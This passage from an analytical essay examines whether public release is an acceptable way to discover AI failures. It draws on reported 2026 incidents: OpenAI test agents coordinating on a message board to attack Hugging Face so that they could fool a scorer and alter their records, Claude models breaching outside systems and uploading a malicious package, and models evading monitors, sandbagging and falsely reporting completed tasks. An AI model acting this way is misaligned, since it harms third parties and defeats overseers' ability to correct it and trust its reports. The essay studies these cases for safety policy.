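| 21 July | OpenAI told the public | 10 after |

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stressed that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. By then, Hugging Face had detected and announced the intrusion. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

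Hugging Face, an outsider, discovered the attack faster than OpenAI did. But it was investigating a break-in to its own systems and could not see the test in which the attack began. The two companies made the connection on 20 July by comparing records. Hugging Face had already replaced some of the credentials that OpenAI's agents had collected, and its investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server. OpenAI might have made the connection without the public announcement, because its own alert of 19 July led responders to the credentials.

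OpenAI now runs a monitor that reads its models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write while they work. The company says that if this monitor had been running in July, it would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made that judgment after studying the incident and improving its ability to detect this kind of behaviour, so it is weaker evidence than detecting a new incident would be.

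The earlier alerts suggest that failing to detect the activity was only part of the problem. On 27 June, responders traced the suspicious activity to the test and to the agents' message board, and advised that the test did not have to stop. Over a week later, the leaders in charge of incident response still did not understand why the agents' messages mattered. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Under that rule, staff would probably have stopped the June run two weeks before the attack.

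OpenAI had also concentrated its checks on models' reasoning on employees who used models for programming, and had paid less attention to research runs. This helps explain how, on 20 July, it could report no serious circumvention of safeguards by the long-running model since the model's return to internal use, a week after agents in research tests had broken into another company.

### Incidents that the victims missed

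The attack prompted developers to search their old records. OpenAI reviewed earlier training and tests and found that in June an experimental agent researching medical spending had broken into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails and texts that the government released to parliament.

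Anthropic began its own review two days after OpenAI's public statement. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. An outside partner had built the tests, and a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner had left them connected to the internet. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident.

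| Case | When it happened | Who noticed | When | Public told | From event to discovery | From event to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI | By 12 August | 24 September | Up to 54 days | 97 days |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | Anthropic | By 24 July | 30 July | 85–114 days for the earliest | 91–120 days for the earliest |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | Anthropic | August | September | 6–8 months | About 7–8 months |

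In the Medicare case, OpenAI recorded the incident and then took another 29 days to notify Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had been "validating and investigating the facts". Anthropic notified its test partner three days after identifying its first three incidents, and contacted the affected organisations the same day. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's review covered billions of runs and Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000. But until Services Australia knew about the weakness, it could not protect the portal from anyone else who found it.

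OpenAI sent the warning to an inbox for security tips from the public, where it went unread for more than 35 hours. The warning took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Gupta's complaint about Sydney had similarly been overlooked on a public forum, although in this case the developer gave the warning.

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) lists activity at three other Australian bodies and reports that OpenAI had found no evidence that its models had opened anyone's medical records. The cases varied in seriousness. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents failed to bypass access controls and appear to have downloaded only public data.

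Victims are poorly placed to detect such failures. Services Australia and the two organisations that Anthropic first reached had not noticed anything before a developer contacted them. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Australia's investigation will also examine why government systems failed to detect the breach. Only one of the four organisations, Hugging Face, made the discovery itself. The true share may be lower, because incidents that neither the victim nor the developer noticed would not be counted. Some victims may also have noticed an intrusion and blamed a human hacker.

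In one of Anthropic's incidents, outside defences detected the harm but not its source. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 computers had run it. Anthropic used its own transcripts to identify Claude as the author.

Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to customers in June, but they were unlikely to discover this failure by using it. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely unless someone has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. It also found that the classifiers on its released Fable 5 model would have blocked Anthropic's first three incidents. Safeguards like these protect the public, but they also make it harder for outsiders to learn how a model behaves without them.

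### What invited investigators could see

OpenAI invited two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the Hugging Face attack. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and let them talk to staff. The two organisations identified about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack, according to Forlini.

METR and Redwood also corrected OpenAI's report, which explains the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to find solutions to the test. They found that the agents already had a way to produce answers, and that most attacked to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Hiding the answers more securely would therefore not have removed the agents' reason to attack.

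But OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the earlier alerts and OpenAI's later response, so the investigators could explain what the agents did but not why staff had failed to stop them. OpenAI is conducting its own review of that question.

Anthropic has agreed to give METR wider access to investigate all four of Anthropic's incidents. METR may examine transcripts from outside the periods when the incidents occurred, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, and both sides must agree to any extension. Before the investigation began, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic discovered that its first search had overlooked some tests with internet access, including one that contained the fourth incident.

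Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. Outsiders could not have run this search without the company's records, and they would also have struggled to establish why the models acted as they did.

In July, Anthropic attributed its incidents mostly to the faulty setup, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It later reran parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Mythos 5 carried on even when it was clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It admitted that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed.

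Outsiders can check that interpretation only because Anthropic found the incident and chose to publish the Mythos 5 transcript.

These investigations do support one part of the case for learning from failures in use. Anthropic had no warning of misbehaviour this severe from its audits before release, partly because it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. In the exercise it has since built, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the exercise was simulated, so the result may not predict what they would do to a real target.

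### Was the attack a warning shot?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called it a major warning shot and thought it might be the last. She felt that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating researchers had documented six months earlier to AI taking control from humans. She expected that within another six months agents could probably keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. The operation could then weaken the company's monitoring and draw in newer models while staff handed over more of their work to AI.

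Her argument relies heavily on concealment. The agents had tried to alter the records of their own actions to deceive the automatic scorer. She acknowledged that they had made little effort to hide from people, but she thought they could easily have done so and that later agents might.

OpenAI described the incident as an outlier, produced by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The test contained tasks that may have been impossible, the agents could work on them for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their assignments. There is good evidence that the tasks mattered. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved were about 22% of the 898 in the test, but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. A reader who replied to Cotra similarly suggested that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete a task and that hiding information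 had become a useful way to do it.

This account makes the attack easier to understand, but it is only partly reassuring. Developers can remove impossible tasks from a test, but they won't always know which tasks are impossible. OpenAI found that probing of forbidden systems had increased during one of the training runs that contributed to the model, which suggests that training had strengthened the tendency before the test began. An agent whose only aim is a good score also still has a reason to deceive any people who score it.

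Anthropic's incidents fit Cotra's fears less well. Each involved a single copy of Claude, which did not work with other agents or try to hide what it had done. Anthropic considered them more severe than anything it had reported before, but not a new kind of misalignment.

Cotra also worried that companies might play down future incidents, which could happen even if agents don't get better at hiding. Hugging Face had already announced the attack when OpenAI identified its agents as responsible, so it would have been hard for OpenAI to stay silent. In the Medicare case and Anthropic's first three incidents, the public might never have learned that an AI model was responsible if the developer had said nothing.

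## At what level of capability does release stop being an acceptable test?

The fourth premise of the argument for release is that the harm done before a correction is tolerable. Microsoft could reasonably have said this of Sydney's insults, but the premise would be false for a chatbot that helped someone release a deadly virus, however quickly the developer withdrew the chatbot. Somewhere between these cases, learning from failures in public use stops being acceptable.

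### The harm before a correction

A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate where that limit lies. Suppose the public has λ conversations a week with a chatbot, and a fraction p of them fail in the same way, so λp failures occur each week. Each failure does harm h and has a probability r of leading to a report that reaches someone who can act. The developer takes T weeks to fix the problem after the first report.

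On average 1/r failures occur up to and including the first one reported, just as a person rolling a die needs six rolls on average to get a six. Another λpT failures occur while the developer works on the fix. The expected harm before correction is therefore:

h(1/r + λpT)

Take 500 million conversations a week, one failure per million conversations, one report per thousand failures and half a week to make the fix. About 1,000 failures occur before the developer hears of the problem, which takes two weeks, and 250 more occur during the repair. The table shows what happens when one or more of these numbers change:

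| Case | Failures up to first report | Failures during repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1,000 | 250 | 1,250 |
| Repair takes half as long | 1,000 | 125 | 1,125 |
| Twice as many failures lead to reports | 500 | 250 | 750 |
| A tenth as many conversations | 1,000 | 25 | 1,025 |
| Every failure reported, instant repair | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In this example, better reporting helps more than faster repair. Releasing the model to a tenth of the users barely reduces the total number of failures, because it still takes about 1,000 failures to produce a report, although they accumulate over 20 weeks instead of two. There is also a 5% chance that 3,000 failures will pass without a report.

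Repair time matters much more when a fault is common and easy to notice. If one conversation in 10,000 fails and one failure in ten leads to a report, the developer receives the first report after about ten failures, but 25,000 more occur if the repair takes half a week. Grok's antisemitic posts were closer to this case.

Internal testing reduces the harm differently, by catching some faults before release. If tests had a 50% chance of catching the fault in the original example, the expected number of failures would fall from 1,250 to 625.

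Even with perfect reporting and an instant fix, one failure still occurs, because users can report only what has already happened. Release therefore stops being an acceptable test once a single failure would be intolerable. When reporting is poor, it stops being acceptable at a much lower level of capability. If 1,250 failures occur before the fix, each must do less than 1/1,250 of the total harm people will accept.

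### Where the calculation breaks down

The formula assumes that failures occur independently and at a steady rate. But when someone publishes a working jailbreak, thousands of people can use it the same day. Agents can also influence each other, as they did on the message board before the attack on Hugging Face. In such cases, most of the harm may occur in a single burst, before a report can help prevent it.

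The formula is also useless if a model chooses when to fail. A model might behave well while it expects people to correct it, and misbehave only once they no longer can. No one would then have any failures to report until it was too late to correct the model.

No public evidence shows a released model doing this, but some of the necessary abilities are improving. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, says the model was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI noted that these findings came largely from tests where it had told the model to evade monitors, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety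 restrictions overall. Two months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading such monitoring in some tests and showed more signs of recognising evaluations. Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that this kind of monitoring has, or will soon have, little value where it matters most, though he thought it could still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape.

### Chat tone, cyberattacks and biological weapons

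Release is an acceptable way to discover a failure if people can see it, someone reports it promptly, the developer can correct it and the harm in the meantime is limited. The same company can meet these conditions for one kind of failure and not for another:

| | Chat tone | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the failure? | The user | The attacker, and perhaps the victim later | The attacker |
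| Who is likely to report it? | The user, unless the tone is pleasing | Researchers and some victims | Researchers, if they find it first |
| What can a correction undo? | Nearly all future harm | Further help from the model, but not past break-ins | Further help from the model, but not an outbreak |
| How bad can one failure be? | Usually distress, occasionally far worse | From trivial to the loss of a power grid | Potentially very many deaths |

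Chat tone usually meets the conditions. The exceptions are flattery, which users may enjoy, and the harm that long conversations may do to vulnerable people.

In cyberattacks, the person who sees a model's safeguards fail is often the attacker, who has every reason to keep quiet, so the developer has to look for misuse itself. Anthropic therefore began keeping customer data from its Fable 5 model for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It admitted that the policy caused real problems with customers.

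The harm also depends on what attackers can already do. If a free program already finds a software flaw, a chatbot that finds it too adds little danger. Defenders can also use the chatbot to find and fix flaws before attackers use them. A model with weak hacking skills can therefore be safe to release, but one that can break into well-protected systems by itself may not be.

Release stops being an acceptable test soonest for biological weapons. A successful attacker would hide the model's role, and withdrawing the model would not stop a disease from spreading. It would be reckless to give the public a model that might provide decisive help in order to find out whether it does. A developer can instead measure the model's ability in a laboratory and pay vetted testers to attack its safeguards, as OpenAI did in its biology bounties.

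A developer may also be unable to take back an ability, even if it never publishes the model's weights. In distillation, one model learns from another's output. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that attackers can use it to copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. The copied model's hidden reasoning is especially useful for this. In an internal test, automated attacks recovered GPT-6 Astra's hidden reasoning 54% of the time under its original safeguards, but succeeded only 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer safeguards cannot take back anything outsiders copied under the old ones.

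### Thresholds in company policies

Developers have written similar limits, called capability thresholds, into their own policies. When a model's dangerous abilities reach a threshold, the policy requires stronger safeguards or restricted release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). It addresses severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

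OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and it needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could open new routes, so it also needs safeguards during development. The stricter rule makes sense because a model that can attack other computers without human help is dangerous before it has any users.

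For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also ties safeguards to levels of dangerous ability. It sets separate thresholds for help with known chemical and biological weapons and help with new ones. The policy once committed Anthropic to pausing if it lacked adequate safeguards, but the company rewrote it in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer necessarily pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published plans and risk reports.

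OpenAI's framework also has an exception for competition. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such a release might make OpenAI's safeguards less useful, since attackers could turn to the rival's model. But it would not make OpenAI's model less dangerous, and two companies with such exceptions could each cite the other's release to justify adjusting their requirements.

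Another weakness is that a threshold specifies when safeguards are necessary but may not specify how good they must be. The critical essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the new structure but objected that the sections on safeguards don't specify the level of assurance safeguards must provide. It concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the company decides what is sufficient.

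OpenAI began rewriting its safety framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The company's new monitoring increased its computing needs by about 20%.

OpenAI has since called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for them in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each successive threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

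OpenAI suggested setting these thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Perplexity could help compare models from different companies, but it does not measure harm. Two models could predict text equally well even if only one had been trained extensively in hacking, so OpenAI would also need the other evaluations it proposed.

### Restricted release

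A developer can give different users different levels of access to a model. In April 2026 Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview available only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a program for finding and repairing flaws in important software. In June it offered the next generation as two products built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted Glasswing partners for defensive work.

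In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was at the Critical level for cybersecurity. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model built an attack on a well-protected browser. When the browser opened an HTML file, the attack escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. Astra also combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. In a separate test on 20 recently disclosed flaws in a browser component, it found and used two more that were previously unknown.

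Fortune (2026) reported that Astra was more capable and more efficient than GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections, then launched the model on 3 September. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the public could use Astra, but that OpenAI reserved its most advanced cybersecurity features for a small group of testers. OpenAI planned to extend access later through Daybreak Blue, its program for defenders.

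Restricting access changes several numbers in the model above. Vetted testers are less likely to misuse what they find and more likely to report it, but they hold far fewer conversations. Suppose they hold 20,000 a week and report half of all failures. If one conversation in a million fails, two failures would occur on average before the first report, compared with 1,000 in the public release. Those two failures would take about 100 weeks to appear. Testers who search deliberately will find many faults sooner, but a small release cannot provide the wide coverage that makes public use valuable.

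A restricted release also relies on safeguards to keep the public from using the dangerous ability. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra itself refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses classifiers and investigates suspicious accounts, because a determined attacker can try again after a refusal.

The company also tested whether the model would attack other systems without being asked. It used the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the Hugging Face attack and put tempting targets around them. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI did not state the number of tests, so readers cannot calculate how high Astra's true rate might be, and Astra may have recognised the traps. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra still received flags for more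 serious misbehaviour, about half as many as Sol, which is better evidence that it improved on Sol than that it is safe.

Monitoring can partly make up for users' failure to report problems. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's public use that involves tools, and can stop a task that seems unauthorised. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes similar monitoring during a training run in September. A model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. At a rate of 500 failures a week, an average of fewer than one more would occur in those 18 minutes. Such monitoring can greatly speed up both reporting and repair if the model cannot evade it.

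### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because internal tests revealed deception and unauthorised actions by the model. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, thought the model sounded more like a faulty product than a rogue hacker, and credited OpenAI for not releasing it.

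Public release was a poor way to discover these faults. If an agent falsely reports that it has completed a task, the user may have no reason to check. If it uses an unsafe outside service without asking, the harm may be done before anyone reads its report. OpenAI could measure both tendencies in tests where it knew exactly what the model had done.

Making the model more cautious risked making it give up too easily. OpenAI's Saachi Jain said that a model must stay within its instructions but also avoid "laziness" when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, which may be connected to its overstepping. A developer that rewards persistence has to check that it isn't also rewarding the model for going beyond its instructions.

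In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) agreed with OpenAI's decision to scrap the model but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it. Nothing would have forced OpenAI to act on the same results if it had been less careful or more desperate for revenue. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI has since invited four organisations to assess its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. This gives outsiders a better view of such decisions, though assessing a model does not in itself give them the power to stop its release.

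OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It was the company's first public model to reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement, and it was at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the models refuse. Mowshowitz called this only a partial remedy.

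### Why the US government stopped Fable 5

Outside discovery did play a decisive part with Fable 5, and a government decided what was tolerable. Three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched, it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The controls led Anthropic to shut off both models.

The controls followed the Amazon researchers' report of a bypass. Lupa.cz's *Anthropic znovu zpřístupnil Fable a Mythos* reports that Amazon's experts alerted the government, while Anthropic has written only that the government became aware of the report. The complaints Goldman reported that week about Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research were a separate matter.

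Anthropic's staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations had tested the safeguards by attacking them for thousands of hours in total, and none had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had told users at launch that perfect resistance was probably impossible. It therefore considered a narrow bypass expected, and objected to the recall of a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. Anthropic argued that if governments applied this standard to everyone, they would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers.

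The two sides disagreed about how much harm a single failure could do. Anthropic thought the harm was close to zero because weaker models could do the same work. The government did not explain its concern in detail in its letter, but officials may have feared that a narrow bypass would lead to a broader one. That fear would have been reasonable for a model with the underlying abilities of Mythos 5, but the evidence Anthropic later published gives it little support. According to Anthropic, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong.

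Fable 5 also had some protection against a first failure. Anthropic had set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones, so a jailbreak that got only slightly past the classifiers would reach harmless material. Anthropic believed that Amazon's method got only as far as this margin. If so, the margin let outsiders reveal a weakness at little risk. It also meant refusing more legitimate work, and it would not help in the same way against someone who found a universal jailbreak first and told nobody.

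Outsiders found this flaw very quickly, but they wanted it known, so the episode does not show that they would find a dangerous one as quickly.

### Do the lessons carry forward?

Restricted release gives developers time to learn, but there is a separate dispute over whether the lessons will still apply to a much more capable model. OpenAI's argument depends on progress being continuous, with each model a modest step beyond the last. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI wrote that it used to imagine AGI arriving in a single moment, when systems that solved toy problems would become able to change the world. If that were true, developers could only practise for that moment by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution. By 2025, OpenAI expected the first AGI to be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so each model could teach people how to make the next one safe.

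Recent cybersecurity models give this view some support. OpenAI released its first model at the High level in February 2026 and strengthened its safeguards with each launch before Astra reached the Critical level seven months later. OpenAI also turned the Hugging Face attack into a test for Astra.

Steady progress in ability can produce a sudden rise in danger. Suppose a cyberattack has ten steps, all of which must succeed. A model that completes each step half the time will complete the whole attack about once in 1,000 attempts. At 80% per step it will succeed about 11% of the time, and at 95% about 60%. Users of the weakest model might never see a complete attack. A laboratory that measured each step separately would have much better warning of the rise.

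OpenAI wrote that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive for future systems". For example, it had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, but the successor that followed within weeks, GPT-6.1 Astra, was worse in two important respects. The good behaviour had not carried over reliably, but the earlier tests still worked on the new model and detected the decline.

Miles Brundage, who had defended the staged release of GPT-2 as iterative deployment, objected to how OpenAI used it in this argument. He had worked on that release and denied that the caution behind it depended on expecting a sudden leap to AGI. He also objected to judging the caution by what happened later. If a model has a 10% chance of causing serious harm, delaying it will look unnecessary nine times out of ten, but the delay may still have been right. Brundage feared that OpenAI was placing the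 burden of proof on people who wanted to slow down, a burden that is especially hard to meet when the first clear proof of danger would be a disaster.

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a deeper objection in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that people must align AI correctly on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. They can make many attempts with weaker systems, but a method that works on those may fail at the dangerous level, and nobody would be left to correct it. In the harm calculation, this is the one unavoidable failure, with h at its maximum.

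Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher whom Wentworth quoted, replied the same year. He agreed that people have to succeed on the first critical try, but argued that researchers can still learn useful things beforehand by building small examples of misalignment, trying to understand models' internal workings, and studying open theoretical questions. But they have no guarantee that anyone will stop development if the problems remain unsolved. Engineers whose bridge keeps collapsing have to find the cause, while an AI company can often build a more capable model without understanding the last one. Christiano therefore thought that having a single critical try makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but affects the science much less.

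His reply supports learning from failures, though much of that learning can take place in a laboratory. OpenAI would still need to show that it can learn something from public release that it cannot learn from experiments, vetted testers and internal use. For chatbots, one such argument is that release covers a wider range of ordinary behaviour, but this argument is weak for a model whose critical failure would occur only once.

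There may also be no single critical try. Dangerous abilities could appear gradually in several companies' models, and some failures could be serious but survivable. That would leave more chances to learn than Yudkowsky expects, but it would also make it harder for any company to know when it must stop experimenting on the public.

Both sides could make testable claims. To support the continuous view, a developer could publish a forecast of how its next model will fail, then test its existing safeguards on that model in a sealed environment before improving them. If the forecasts and safeguards held up across several large increases in ability, there would be more reason to apply lessons from one model to the next. The developer would also have to show that the results did not depend on models recognising the tests.

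Yudkowsky's side can't reasonably be expected to produce the catastrophe it predicts, but it could name the ability that it expects to make old lessons fail, such as hiding plans from monitors, and show that safeguards work up to that ability and then break down. Astra's growing skill at evading monitors is some evidence for this, but the skill improved under instruction and alongside better behaviour in other tests. Neither side has settled the matter, and being wrong is more serious in some fields than in others. A developer that wrongly expects lessons about chat tone to carry forward can apologise and restore the old model, but a developer that makes the same mistake about safeguards against biological weapons may not get a chance to correct it.
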